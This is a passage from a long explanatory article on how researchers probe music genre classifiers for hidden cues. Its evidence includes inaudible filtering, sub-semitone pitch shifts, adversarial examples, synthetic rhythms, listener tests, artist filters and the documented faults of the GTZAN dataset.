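| Scattering, one layer | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
| Scattering, two layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

An inaudible change lowered the one-layer system's score on the random split by nearly 48 percentage points. This result is more convincing than the test with the Western swing song, because the researchers used their analysis of the system to choose a single filter and applied it to every recording. A listener also clearly could not treat the cue as a reason to apply the label.

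The strict split never puts the same artist in both the training and test data. Under it, the decision tree that used only the 12 numbers describing inaudible low frequencies fell from 60.4% to 22.5% accuracy, where chance is 10%. Much of the cue therefore seems to be something shared by repeated recordings or by one artist's recordings, possibly turntable rumble or a quirk of the recording equipment.

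The fall in accuracy probably overstates how much the classifiers had gained from this cue. On the strict split, the one-layer system lost more than 32 points, although the 12 inaudible features alone gave accuracy only about 12 points above chance. The features are logarithms, and a 30-decibel cut divides an amplitude by about 32, so filtering can lower all 12 features by roughly 3.5 each at once. These classifiers label a recording by its distance from training examples, and shifts that large can change those distances substantially even if the features carry little information about genre.

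Retraining the classifiers on filtered recordings would show whether they needed the inaudible sound or had only come to depend on it. If accuracy recovered fully, they did not need it. Any remaining loss would measure how much it had contributed. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues recommend removing inaudible frequencies before training where they are irrelevant, which takes little effort and has no obvious disadvantage for recognising genre.

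### Shifting the pitch by less than a semitone

Neural networks that learn their own features can pick up cues that no engineer thought to include. Qin and Lerch (2019), in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, tested whether one such network depended on how musicians had tuned their instruments. The international standard sets the A above middle C at 440 Hz, but performers may tune higher or lower, sometimes by a quarter-tone or more. Listeners don't judge a song's genre differently because of its tuning.

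Qin and Lerch adapted a pretrained music-tagging network to GTZAN and FMA-Small. They then made 60 versions of the test recordings, with pitches from about five semitones below the original to five above, all at the original tempo. Accuracy was highest at the original pitch (88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-Small) and tended to fall as the shift grew.

Accuracy fell unevenly, peaking at or near every whole semitone and dipping in between, with swings of up to about 10%. Shifting a song up by one semitone multiplies each frequency by 2^(1/12), or about 1.059, so every note lands on the pitch of another standard note. A, for example, moves from 440 Hz to 466 Hz, where A sharp normally is. Shifting the song up by half a semitone moves every note off the standard pitches. A then moves to 453 Hz, between two keys of the piano.

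Damage from the pitch-shifting software can't explain this pattern, because it should grow with the size of the shift, and half a semitone did more harm than a whole one. Qin and Lerch also reviewed the software's code and talked to its developers to make sure that it did not handle some shifts better than others. They reported the accuracy at every step, so they did not need a search.

The effect was strong for pop, slight for rock and almost absent for jazz. Qin and Lerch suggest this is because synthesisers usually default to 440 Hz, while players of acoustic instruments choose their own tuning, which gives the network more varied examples. The network may have used exact tuning as a sign of pop. It may also have learned to detect notes at standard pitches, and so detected them less well when they were shifted. Either would produce the dips, but the second is more a failure to generalise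 than a shortcut to the label.

When Qin and Lerch included shifted copies in the training data, the peaks and dips disappeared. This partly answers Sturm's doubts about training on altered music. The copies removed a specific weakness, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the network understood genre any better afterwards. However, researchers usually shift pitch-shifted copies by whole semitones, which would leave the notes at standard pitches and might not fix the problem.

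Pitch shifts can still mislead some newer audio classifiers. *Evaluating Fake Music Detection Performance Under Audio Augmentations (2025)* tested a program that tries to detect AI-generated music, not to recognise genre. Lowering the pitch of songs from the music generator Suno by two semitones, which any music editor can do, made the detector rate them as highly genuine, although people would barely notice a difference in how real the songs sounded.

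### Changes optimised to cause errors

A tester with access to a network's internal workings can directly compute a change to the input that makes the network misclassify it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and first studied the idea with images. *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) applied it to genre classifiers trained on GTZAN and on the Latin Music Database, the collection on which DeSPerF had won its MIREX contest.

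Their program starts with a recording and a target label, such as reggae for a Mozart symphony. For every number in the recording's spectrum, it calculates whether a small increase or decrease would raise the network's score for "reggae". It nudges each number that way, adjusts the result to correspond to a playable sound, and repeats these steps up to 100 times. The total change is measured in decibels below the music. At 20 decibels the change has a hundredth of the music's energy, and at 30 decibels a thousandth.

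Kereliuk and colleagues altered ten recordings to try to make the network give each one every GTZAN label in turn, and failed in only one of the 100 cases. When they required the network to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label, the changes averaged 26.8 decibels below the music, or about 1/480 of its energy. Listeners can hear the changes, unlike those in the image experiments, but the distortion is very minor and does not change the melody, rhythm, words or instruments.

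In a larger test, the same technique reduced a GTZAN classifier's accuracy from 49%, which was low because the researchers used a strict split, to chance. A second program assigned the final labels using features from the network, and the researchers had designed the adversary to mislead only the network.

Before the attack, both types of network trained on the Latin Music Database had a normalised accuracy of 63%. The attack reduced accuracy to 3% for the network that processes each short slice of sound separately, with changes averaging about 1/6,000 of the music's energy. Accuracy fell to 21% for the convolutional network, which looks for patterns across about two seconds, and the changes needed were around a ninth of the music's energy, too large to be subtle. Training on adversarial examples helped neither network much. Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 6% for the first network and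 stayed at 21% for the second, while both became less accurate on unaltered music.

Kereliuk and colleagues cite an explanation from image research for why such tiny changes work. A network adds up many weighted inputs, so small changes to all of them can accumulate. Suppose a unit receives 513 numbers, the size of one slice in this experiment, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Raising every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every number with a negative weight by 0.01 increases the sum by 513 × 0.01 = 5.13. If the directions are chosen at random, the sum typically moves by only √513 × 0.01, or about 0.23, which is roughly 1/23 as much.

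The same arithmetic might also make a network that responded to sensible musical properties vulnerable, because it would add up just as many inputs. An adversarial example therefore proves that a network can fail on music that sounds unchanged to people, but it gives little evidence about which cue produced the network's accuracy on normal recordings.

More recent work supports the same conclusion. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues (2026)* identifies frequencies sufficient for a classifier to return its label, then searches for changes in their strength that alter the label. A half-minute GTZAN excerpt has about 240,000 frequencies, and the search could change at most 1,000 of them. It altered the label in 99% of attempts, and 79% of the successful attempts changed only one frequency.

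That result is striking, but its importance depends on how large the changes were. A strong boost to one frequency would sound like a steady tone running through the excerpt. The paper's comparison of several models may be more useful for understanding what they learned. Within a genre, the frequencies necessary for a correct label followed similar patterns across models, which suggests that the recordings strongly influenced what the models used.

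### Which changes are better evidence

An ordinary change with a fixed setting is usually better evidence of what a classifier has learned than a change searched for to make it fail. The 20 Hz filter and the half-semitone shift each alter an identifiable property, and the effect is averaged over recordings not selected for failure. Both also resemble changes made in real music, since engineers remove low rumble and bands tune differently. Sturm's test with the Western swing song falls between the two kinds, because equalisation is ordinary but he searched for the settings.

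Adversarial changes are more relevant when somebody has a reason to cheat. Someone trying to get a track past an automatic filter will look for the one change that works, so the average effect of equalisation gives the filter's owner little reassurance.

Someone testing a new genre classifier could start with a filter at 20 Hz, a shift of half a semitone and a modest cut in treble, choosing the settings before seeing any labels. They could also include a whole-semitone shift, because an equal drop in performance from both shifts would suggest that the processing or pitch in general was responsible, not tuning. If one change causes a large drop, the next step is to retrain the classifier with that property removed or varied. If none does, the classifier may still be using the artist's voice or the sound of a particular studio, which these changes leave largely intact.

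## Testing with artificial rhythms and music the system selects

Real recordings differ in many ways at once, so a tester can instead build sounds in which only one property varies. *PitchBench* (2026), a test of how well language models that accept sound can hear pitch, similarly uses generated notes so that the testers know the exact pitch, start and length of every note and can make as many combinations as they need. A tester can also generate music at random and keep whatever the classifier labels most confidently, to learn what kind of sound it gives each label. Sturm has used both methods.

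### Identical bursts at different speeds

To test DeSPerF, the rhythm classifier from the tempo experiments, Sturm made a 68-millisecond burst of noise covering all the frequencies that the program measures. He repeated the burst at perfectly regular intervals to make 200 recordings that differed only in speed, from 50 to 260 bursts a minute, each about 0.8% faster than the last.

None of DeSPerF's seven dance labels is correct for a series of identical bursts. DeSPerF returned different labels for different ranges of speed, and its neural network often gave one label a high probability. A classifier that ignored speed would presumably have returned the same label for all 200 recordings.

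The ranges were related to the tempos of the training recordings. For jive, quickstep and tango, the burst rates that produced the label matched the dance's tempo, half that tempo and double that tempo. Only half the tempo matched for samba, and only double for cha cha and rumba. Sturm had applied the same factors to these three dances in his tempo-only program. He suggests that DeSPerF uses some cue to treat each recording as having the tempo that best separates it from the other dances.

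There may be no such cue, because nothing in DeSPerF's features marks one pulse as the beat. If the instruments in a cha cha at 120 BPM also play halfway between the beats, the sound repeats every quarter of a second, as it does with 240 bursts a minute. A samba at 100 BPM has two beats to the bar, so a strong accent in each bar recurs 50 times a minute. DeSPerF may have learned the most prominent repetition in each dance, which can be faster or slower than the beat that dancers count. A tester could check this by adding quieter bursts between the main ones and seeing whether DeSPerF switches to the label it gives a faster train of bursts.

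### Stressing every second, third or fourth burst

Metre was another possible cue, so Sturm repeated the experiment with a stress on every second, third or fourth burst. He created the stress either by giving the stressed bursts four times the amplitude of the others or by filtering out the frequencies below 1,000 Hz from the unstressed bursts. With 200 speeds for each combination of metre and type of stress, this made 1,200 recordings.

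A classifier that recognised waltzes by their three beats to the bar should have favoured "waltz" when every third burst was stressed. DeSPerF showed no clear sign of doing so. At most speeds, it gave the same label whether the stress fell on every second, third or fourth burst. The most common result, at 24 of the 200 speeds, was "cha cha" for all three. DeSPerF did label some stressed bursts "waltz" at 80 to 90 bursts a minute, the speed of a slow waltz, though it had not given unstressed bursts that label at those speeds. But Sturm found that stressing every third burst did not explain the difference.

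The features should have captured the pattern of loud and soft bursts. At 87 bursts a minute, the sound matches itself best after three bursts, or 2.07 seconds, and DeSPerF measures delays of up to four seconds. But the difference in loudness may have had too little effect on the features, because they are based on logarithms of energy. Four times the amplitude is a difference of 12 decibels, while the faint background noise in the recordings was about 60 decibels below the bursts. A mismatch between a loud and a soft burst therefore has little effect compared with a mismatch between a burst and the gap after it.

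The filtered version largely avoids this problem. More than half of the frequency bands that DeSPerF measures lie below 1,000 Hz, so removing them changes a burst considerably, yet the results were nearly the same. Most likely, the network had learned to give the three-beat repetition little weight. The repetition was of little use in training because the slow waltzes in Ballroom are easy to identify by their speed.

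A stress on every third burst is a crude form of metre, and a real waltz accompaniment might affect DeSPerF in ways that noise bursts do not. Still, the result makes it less likely that metre determines which dances DeSPerF treats as twice or half as fast.

### Random patterns at jive tempo

In *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, Sturm compares the composition test to a professor marking random compositions by naive students. The professor says how well each piece represents a genre, and Sturm keeps the ones marked as perfect. If the professor knows what disco is, the pieces marked as perfect disco should sound like disco.

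For the rhythm version, Sturm generated two-bar patterns for kick drum, snare, tom and hi-hat, which are typical jive instruments. He divided each beat into four equal steps. At each step, each instrument had a one-in-four chance of playing, and each note was equally likely to be stressed or unstressed. He also put a stressed kick on the first beat of every bar, chose a tempo between 168 and 176 BPM (the permitted range for jive), and repeated the pattern for 15 seconds. These conditions were meant to favour the system.

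DeSPerF labelled 447 of the 6,020 patterns with maximum confidence:

| Label | Patterns | Share of the 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Jive | 128 | 29% |
| Waltz | 122 | 27% |
| Tango | 79 | 18% |
| The other four dances | 118 | 26% |

Jive was the most common label, with twice the share it would have if all seven labels were equally common. Every pattern had four beats to the bar, so all 122 confident waltz labels were wrong. Tempo may explain many of these errors, because the waltz label includes Viennese waltz, whose tempo range overlaps with that of jive. Tempo alone can't explain the 79 tango labels, since tangos are normally about 128 BPM.

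Sturm found it hard to hear any resemblance between the selected patterns and the dances they were meant to represent, and had similar results with the other labels. He judged this himself, without a panel of listeners. The patterns also gave DeSPerF little chance of selecting a good match. If a typical jive part for one instrument has eight notes in its 32 steps, the chance of generating exactly that part is 0.25⁸ × 0.75²⁴, or about 1 in 65 million. Near matches would be more common, but jives use swung notes, which often fall about two thirds of the way through a beat, and a grid of quarter-beats has no step there.

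Probably very few of the 6,020 patterns were therefore good jives, and even an excellent judge could not have found many. The useful evidence is DeSPerF's unjustified certainty, since a judge who knew jive would have rejected nearly all the patterns.

### Mixes of loops for ten genres

In 2012, Sturm ran a similar test on the two genre classifiers whose errors he had studied, one based on AdaBoost and the other on sparse representation. He used the 1,198 short loops that came with Apple's GarageBand, a program for making music at home. The loops include disco drum patterns, country banjo, reggae bass and hip hop scratching. He mixed four randomly chosen loops, each repeated to fill 30 seconds, and gave the result to the classifiers, which he had trained on all of GTZAN.

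He kept a mix as representative of a genre only if the classifier assigned it to that genre with very high confidence. The AdaBoost system had to give the genre a probability above 99.9%, and the sparse-representation system had to give it a confidence score at least 1.7 times that of any other genre. About one random mix in five met these conditions. That rate is already suspicious, because four loops chosen at random will rarely make a representative example of any genre.

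The classifiers also assigned some labels far more often than others. The AdaBoost system's most common labels were country (25%) and rock (23%), and it assigned pop less than 1% of the time. The sparse-representation system assigned reggae 35% of the time, classical 20%, and country less than 1%.

Sturm took one mix per genre from each system, 20 in all, and played about ten seconds of each to listeners, who chose its genre from the ten in GTZAN. To make sure the listeners knew the genres, he first played them ten real excerpts, one per genre, chosen from GTZAN as good examples. Anyone who made a mistake could not continue, and twenty people passed.

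### The statistics of the listening test

If the genre a listener picks has nothing to do with the genre the system intended, each answer has a one-in-ten chance of matching. This holds even for a listener who picks jazz far too often, because each genre is the intended answer for the same number of mixes. If the answers are also independent of each other, the number of matches N among 20 follows a binomial distribution:

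P(N = k) = C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 answers match. The mean is 20 × 0.1 = 2, and the variance is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. The probabilities are:

| Matching answers | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% |
| 1 | 27.0% |
| 2 | 28.5% |
| 3 | 19.0% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% |

A listener would need at least five matches to do better than chance at the usual 5% significance level. The best listener had four, two had none, and the average was 1.85. Sturm could not rule out guessing for any listener, and found no significant difference between the mixes from the two systems.

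No listener scored high enough to rule out guessing, but this is weak evidence that nobody recognised anything, because someone who recognised a few mixes could easily score below five. The combined result is more persuasive. The 20 listeners gave 400 answers, of which 37 matched the intended genre, and chance would give 40. If they had been right even a fifth of the time, about 80 would have matched. However, all the listeners heard the same 20 mixes, so their answers are not independent, and one unusual mix could affect 20 of them. The test is good evidence about those 20 mixes and weaker evidence about the thousands of others the systems might have chosen.

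For some mixes, most listeners agreed on a genre that differed from the system's label. The sparse-representation system's reggae mix contained a loud banjo, and 90% of the listeners called it country. The AdaBoost system's rock mix had a walking acoustic bass, and 70% called it jazz. The classifiers' labels were based on something other than what these listeners heard. For other mixes, listeners complained that several genres seemed to be combined, as one would expect from random loops.

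As a useful control, a musician could make one mix per genre from the same loops. If listeners recognised the genres, the poor results would be due to the systems' choices. If they did not, the loops would be a poor way to represent the genres.

### Confidence on strange inputs

Sturm anticipated the objection that random mixes are not real music. He replied that testing with more real songs would not reveal what a classifier has learned to label as a genre, just as giving Clever Hans more sums would not have revealed that the horse couldn't do arithmetic. It would be better to ask the horse which sums make 5, much as Sturm's test had the classifier select the mixes that fit a given genre label.

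But a classifier learns to separate classes, which doesn't require it to know what a typical member looks like. Imagine a program that only has to tell rumbas from quicksteps and computes its confidence in "quickstep" from the tempo t:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (t − 154)))

This gives 99.3% for a normal quickstep tempo of 204 BPM and over 99.9999% for 300 BPM. The program would label nearly every real rumba and quickstep correctly, but a tester who asked for the music it rates most likely to be a quickstep would get something far too fast to dance to.

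Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune demonstrated the problem in image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They started with random images, altered them repeatedly, and kept the versions that raised a network's confidence in a label. Every run on a network that reads handwritten digits took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that people could not recognise as digits but that the network labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool, but its median confidence for patterned images still reached 88%.

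Their leading explanation is that these networks estimate p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x, but not p(x), the probability of encountering that input. The range of inputs that a network labels "starfish" can extend far beyond anything that resembles a photograph of a starfish. A system that also estimated p(x) could detect that an input was unusual and lower its confidence.

The sparse-representation system in Sturm's genre study has a similar weakness. For each genre k, it measures an error Jₖ, the part of the recording that the excerpts from that genre fail to explain. Its confidence score is

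C(k) = (J_max − Jₖ) / Σ(J_max − Jₗ)

where J_max is the largest error and the sum runs over all ten genres. Suppose the error is 0.95 for reggae, 0.99 for eight other genres and 1.00 for the last, where 1 means that a genre explains nothing. Reggae then scores 0.05/0.13 = 0.38 and its nearest rivals 0.01/0.13 = 0.08. This easily passes the 1.7 threshold, although the reggae excerpts explain almost none of the recording. A mix of unrelated loops could well produce errors like these. Sturm could have reduced the problem by also requiring a low error.

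Given this objection, a system's confident labels for nonsense don't prove that it uses the wrong cues on ordinary music. They still count against the claim that the system has learned to recognise disco, because a person who can recognise disco can both pick out a good example and reject a bad one. Someone who only wants to sort ordinary recordings can reasonably care less about this failure.

The objection is also weaker for the noise bursts, even though they are at least as strange as the loop mixes. If the bursts had been too unusual for DeSPerF to handle sensibly, we would not expect its labels to follow the tempos of real dances. Time stretching had also already shown that speed affects its labels for real music.

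Strange inputs can also reveal real cues. The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved often contained something distinctive of the label, such as red stitching for a baseball. About 64% of the images evolved for one network that classifies photographs got the same label from a second network of the same design, but only about a fifth got the same label from a network of a different design. Such inputs therefore reveal both cues that come from the training data and quirks of a single network.

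### Making the artificial music less strange

A tester can avoid giving the classifier unfamiliar inputs by training it on artificial music too. *The Kiki-Bouba Challenge* (Sturm and Collins, 2014) presents programs that compose music in two invented genres. Kiki is fast and chaotic, with passages that speed up, while Bouba is slow and sounds like a choral funeral march. The programs can produce unlimited recordings, and nobody can dispute the labels or the rules behind them.

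A classifier can tell these artificial genres apart without learning the rules that define them. Sturm and Collins trained a simple classifier on 500 of these recordings, using only how often the sound wave crosses zero and how much that rate varies. It made no mistakes on 500 new recordings, although it had no direct information about form, harmony or rhythm. Artificial genres make it easier to find out which rules a system has learned, because a tester can change one rule and generate the music again. They can't show what the system would learn from real disco, and Sturm and Collins accept that a system that solved their challenge would probably be useless for real genres.

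Other researchers have tried to produce realistic sounds from a classifier. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (2016) presents auralisation, which turns the features a genre network has learned back into sound so that researchers can hear what each part of the network responds to.

In *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) studied a program that detects singing. They trained a second network to generate short excerpts resembling pop music, then searched only its outputs for those that made the detector most or least confident. The "singing" excerpts had more sustained, harmonic sound and fewer drum hits, and the "no singing" ones had stronger drums and bass. When the search went too far, it produced sparse, unrealistic sounds that got extremely high scores, much like the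 images of Nguyen and colleagues.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the detector has captured the concept of singing, but the generator may partly explain this result. If singing and quiet accompaniment tend to go together in the pop music the generator learned to imitate, a detector that responded only to weak drums and bass might also select excerpts with voices. Initial listening tests supported the researchers' interpretation of the excerpts, but the researchers left a large listening test for later.

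*MUSE-Explainer* (2025) starts from an existing score and makes a series of small changes until the classifier assigns a different label, which keeps the altered scores close to real music. This suits classifiers that take notation as input, where each change is a musical edit that a person can inspect. The method would need considerable adaptation to work on recordings.

*Leveraging pre-trained autoencoders for interpretable prototype learning of music audio* (2024) is the closest successor to Sturm's composition test. Its classifier learns a few prototypes for each genre and labels a recording by the prototypes it resembles. Training moves each prototype closer to real examples of its genre, and a decoder turns the prototypes into sound. With ten prototypes per genre, the classifier's normalised accuracy was 86.9% on a cleaned version of GTZAN.

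The prototypes don't sound like real pieces of music. The researchers describe them as "sonic textures" and conclude that, for most classes, the models rely more on texture than on complex patterns in time. Still, the researchers could identify many of the genres by ear without knowing the labels, which Sturm's listeners could not do with the loop mixes. This suggests that the classifier had learned something audible and relevant about those genres, although the listeners were the researchers themselves.

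The lack of rhythm in the prototypes is harder to interpret. The same decoder reproduced real excerpts much better than the prototypes, so the researchers attribute the missing rhythm to the averaging involved in learning a prototype. Averaging disco tracks whose beats don't line up would blur the rhythm but preserve the overall sound, even if the classifier could use both. Stretching or rearranging the beats of real test recordings would show whether the classifier's labels depend on rhythm.

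## Checking for repeated recordings, shared artists and other collections

A tester can also change which recordings are in the test set without altering their sound. Accuracy on held-back recordings is meant to measure how well a classifier labels music it wasn't trained on. It can't do this if the training set contains a copy of a test recording, or another song with the same singer, band and studio, because the classifier can then find the label by matching the copy or the singer, which wouldn't help it with a new artist.

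Splitting a collection at random does little to prevent this. John Lee Hooker performs 12 of GTZAN's 100 blues excerpts. If a researcher assigned each excerpt to the training or test set by coin toss, a Hooker excerpt in the test set would have a 0.5¹¹ chance, or about 1 in 2,000, of having no other Hooker excerpt in the training set. Most researchers train on more than half of the collection, which makes the chance even smaller.

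### GTZAN's faults

GTZAN came without artist names or titles, so nobody could look up which recordings were repeated, and few people listened for repeats. Among the 100 works that used the collection up to 2012, Sturm found only five by other researchers that showed any sign that someone had listened to it. One was the 2006 paper by Bergstra and colleagues, who had the impression that no artist appeared twice.

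In *An Analysis of the GTZAN Music Genre Dataset*, Sturm (2012) used an automatic fingerprinting service to recognise about 60% of the dataset's excerpts. He identified most of the others from lyrics, album listings and his own and his friends' knowledge. By 2013 only 81 excerpts remained unidentified, and he calculated that the 1,000 excerpts came from at most 329 artists. Nine artists perform all the blues excerpts. Bob Marley performs 35 of the reggae excerpts, and Britney Spears performs 24 of the pop excerpts.

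| Fault | Count in 2012 | Count in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of another excerpt | 50 | 50 |
| Same recording as another excerpt, but not an exact copy | 22 | 21 |
| Different version of the same song | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong label | 44 clear, 64 debatable | 93 |

He also listed about 15 excerpts with static, clipping, skips or other distortion. The worst is a reggae excerpt whose last 25 seconds are useless. One Queen song appears twice, once labelled rock and once labelled metal, so a classifier that gives both copies the same label must get at least one wrong.

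The repetitions are matters of fact, but the number of wrong labels depends on how each label is defined. In 2012 Sturm judged the labels by musical criteria and by the tags that listeners had given the songs on last.fm. He objected, for example, to the "blues" label on 24 excerpts by Clifton Chenier and Buckwheat Zydeco, because their music is Cajun or zydeco. In 2013 he defined each label by the most common tags of the excerpts that carry it, and counted an excerpt as mislabelled if its own tags fitted its label's definition very badly or another label's too well. Under this rule the zydeco is no longer mislabelled, because it helps to define "blues" in GTZAN. This is fairer to a program that only has to reproduce GTZAN's labels, though the 2012 approach is closer to what most people would call a mistake.

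Repeated recordings in GTZAN tend to raise accuracy scores and wrong labels tend to lower them, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel out.

### Artist filters

The usual remedy for shared artists is an artist filter, a rule that keeps all of an artist's recordings on the same side of the split. In *Improvements of Audio-Based Music Similarity and Genre Classification*, Pampalk, Flexer and Widmer (2005) tested a program that gave each song the genre of the most similar other song. On 729 songs from a 2004 genre contest, it was 79% accurate without the filter and 64% accurate with it. On a larger private collection, the filter lowered accuracy from 71% to 27%.

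The private collection had 2,522 songs by only 103 artists, about 24 songs each, and all of an artist's songs had the same genre. A program could therefore identify the genre just by recognising the artist. With the filter, classification was still more accurate than always choosing the largest genre, which would have been right about 10% of the time. On the contest songs, always answering "classical" would have scored 44%, so the remaining 64% is less impressive than it looks.

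Flexer (2007), in *A Closer Look on Artist Filters for Musical Genre Classification*, used the same 729 songs to test whether the filter affects all methods equally. He compared spectral features with fluctuation patterns. Spectral features describe the mix of frequencies in very short slices of sound, which is close to the raw sound. Fluctuation patterns describe how strongly the loudness in each of 20 frequency bands pulses at rates of up to ten times a second, which is closer to rhythm.

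| Method | No artist filter | Artist filter | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral features, one model per song | 75.7% | 58.5% | 17.2 |
| Spectral features, one model per genre | 69.0% | 61.2% | 7.8 |
| Fluctuation patterns, one per song | 63.1% | 55.6% | 7.5 |

Without the filter, the most similar training song was by the same artist for 48.8% of the test songs when Flexer used spectral features, but only 24.7% when he used fluctuation patterns. A singer's voice and a studio's equipment affect the spectrum of every song on an album, whereas a band's songs usually differ in rhythm. *Artist filtering for non-western music classification* similarly attributes the "album effect", the advantage of having songs from one album in both the training and test sets, to production conditions such as recording quality, mixing and equalisation.

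The features explain only part of the loss. The second method in the table also uses spectral features, yet it lost less than half as much as the first. It pools sound from all the songs in a genre into one model, which blurs the differences between artists. The first method lost so much because it combined detailed information about the sound with a search for the single most similar song.

Without the filter, one spectral model per song was about 7 and 13 points more accurate than the other two methods. With the filter, neither difference was statistically significant. Accuracy also varied much more between the ten test sets, partly because the jazz and blues genre had only five artists, but Flexer reports that the differences would not have been significant even with the smaller variation found without the filter. A researcher who skipped the filter could therefore have chosen a method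 for an advantage that disappears with new artists.

An artist filter matters for testing a program on music by unfamiliar artists, and for any claim that the program has learned what a genre sounds like. A program used only to label new albums by artists already in the collection can reasonably rely on recognising those artists, so accuracy without the filter is the better guide.

### GTZAN without its repetitions

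Some reviewers of Sturm's 2013 study accepted that GTZAN had faults but argued that the published scores were still comparable, since every system had been tested on data with the same faults. Sturm tested this argument with five systems. Three were simple classifiers that shared one set of features, one used sparse representation, and one used the scattering transform. He trained each system on half of the collection, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

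Removing 68 repetitions and two badly distorted excerpts made little difference to four of the systems. The fifth, a nearest-neighbour classifier, fell from about 63% to 60%. This makes sense because an exact copy of a training recording gives a nearest-neighbour classifier a perfect match, while one extra copy has little effect on a classifier that stores only averages.

Keeping artists apart had a much larger effect, lowering scores by between 7 points for one of the simple classifiers and 25 for the scattering system. The scattering system had clearly beaten all three simple classifiers on random splits, but with the artist filter it was no longer significantly better than two of them. The sparse-representation system came first both times. Sturm concluded that the 100 published works don't allow a meaningful judgement about which system is better. His results show that the artist filter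 can change the rankings, although a system with a large enough lead can stay first.

Even the winning system lost 22 points once both the repetitions and the shared artists were removed. Its F-score, which reflects both missed excerpts and false alarms, fell most for blues, by 77%. In one of the two rounds, it had to learn blues from John Lee Hooker, Kelly Joe Phelps, Buckwheat Zydeco and Magic Slim, then recognise it in Robert Johnson and Stevie Ray Vaughan. A person who knew only those four acts might struggle too. The system may therefore have done worse because it could no longer rely on recognising artists, because it had learned from a narrower sample of the genre, or both.

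In their study of inaudible low frequencies, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues chose the 640 training and 290 test recordings of the strict split by hand. A system using the features behind the published accuracy of 91.4% was 85.6% accurate on a random split and 68.6% on the strict split. Across all six sets of features in the study, accuracy was 15 to 25 percentage points lower on the strict split than on a random one. When they replaced the original learning method with simple decision trees, the drop for the same features was 27 to 35 points. Because the drop depends on the features and the learning method, no fixed correction can turn an old GTZAN score into an artist-filtered one.

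### Estimating how much of a score comes from a confound

A comparison between an ordinary split and a filtered one involves two differently trained systems, so it can't separate the two causes of the loss in blues. In 2019 Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon, in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, proposed a procedure that gives the same trained system both tests:

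1. List the suspected confounds. For GTZAN, they chose shared artists and sound below 20 Hz.

2. For each one, find a change that removes it from the test set without changing the genres. For shared artists, this means leaving out test recordings by artists who are also in the training set. For the low frequencies, it means filtering the recordings.

3. Draw many training sets, and make an ordinary and a changed test set to go with each.

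4. Train many different kinds of system on each training set.

5. Measure the accuracy of every system on all its test sets.

6. Compare the pairs of scores, looking for a general relationship and for methods or genres that depart from it.

The third step is the hardest because a random draw may leave no test recordings by new artists. The researchers start with the bootstrap, a standard technique in which they draw 100 recordings at random for each genre, putting each one back before the next draw. Some recordings come up several times, so the training set contains about 63 different ones, and the remaining 37 or so can serve as the test set. If fewer than ten of these are by artists missing from the training set, the program picks artists at random and reserves all their recordings for testing until it has at least ten recordings, then draws the training set again from the rest. Almost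 every draw for blues needed this extra step, but only about one in a thousand did for disco, which has the most artists.

The researchers drew 40 training sets and combined 12 sets of features with 8 learning methods, which gave 3,840 trained systems. Removing the shared artists' recordings from the test sets lowered normalised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on average. The smaller size of the test sets can't explain this drop, because scores on the smaller set equalled or beat the original 54% of the time when the same number of recordings were removed at random, compared with 13% when shared artists were removed.

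Blues lost the most, 19 points, which was more than half of its average score. Reggae lost almost 30% of its score and pop about 32%, while metal, classical and disco each lost less than 10%. The results for blues, reggae and disco fit the catalogue of artists. Metal and classical have fewer than half as many artists as disco, but they also lost little, so the researchers suggest that these two genres sound distinctive enough for systems to recognise them without relying on familiar artists.

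A straight line describes the relationship between the two scores well:

accuracy without shared artists ≈ 0.712 × ordinary accuracy + 0.034

A system with an ordinary accuracy of 60% would get about 46% on new artists. A system at the chance level of 10% would get 10.5%, so it would lose nothing, as expected. Shared artists therefore accounted for roughly 29% of a typical system's accuracy above chance.

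The four scattering and spectrum systems whose scores on both splits appeared earlier provide a rough check on the line. The two-layer scattering system was 88.0% accurate on the random split, so the line predicts 66.1% on the strict split. Its actual accuracy there was 66.5%. The predictions for the other three systems are off by 5 or 6 percentage points, some too high and some too low. The line is useful for judging how far to discount a score, but it is too imprecise for ranking systems.

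The artist effect changed the order of the methods less than Sturm's results for five systems had suggested. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.91 between the rankings with and without shared artists. If ties are ignored, this means about 95% of pairs of methods kept their order. However, the researchers deliberately included very weak methods, which are easy to rank below strong ones. Swaps may be more common among methods that perform similarly, which are the ones people usually want to compare.

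Filtering out the inaudible sound lowered accuracy by a similar average, 9.8 points, but changed the ranking far more (τ = 0.52). Nearly all the loss came from systems using scattering features, whose scores fell by 41% to 57%, while scores with every other set of features fell by at most 4%. An average loss can therefore hide that one group of systems depends heavily on a cue the others don't use. For scattering systems, the two changes together usually lowered scores by less than the sum of their separate effects, probably because an artist's recordings tend to share the same low-frequency noise.

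The procedure estimates the effect only of confounds that somebody has already thought of. It also changes only the test sets. Every system could learn to recognise individual artists during training, so the experiment can't show how well the same methods would do if the training data discouraged this. The researchers also left their systems untuned so that they could test many of them.

### GTZAN scores in recent papers

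This matters for current results because researchers still test on GTZAN in different ways. Zhang and Qu's 88.99% comes from a five-part split, which can put the same artist in both the training and test data unless the researchers also filter by artist. The 2024 classifier that learned audible prototypes was 86.9% accurate on a cleaned version of GTZAN. Because the tests differed, the two-point gap is weak evidence of which system is better.

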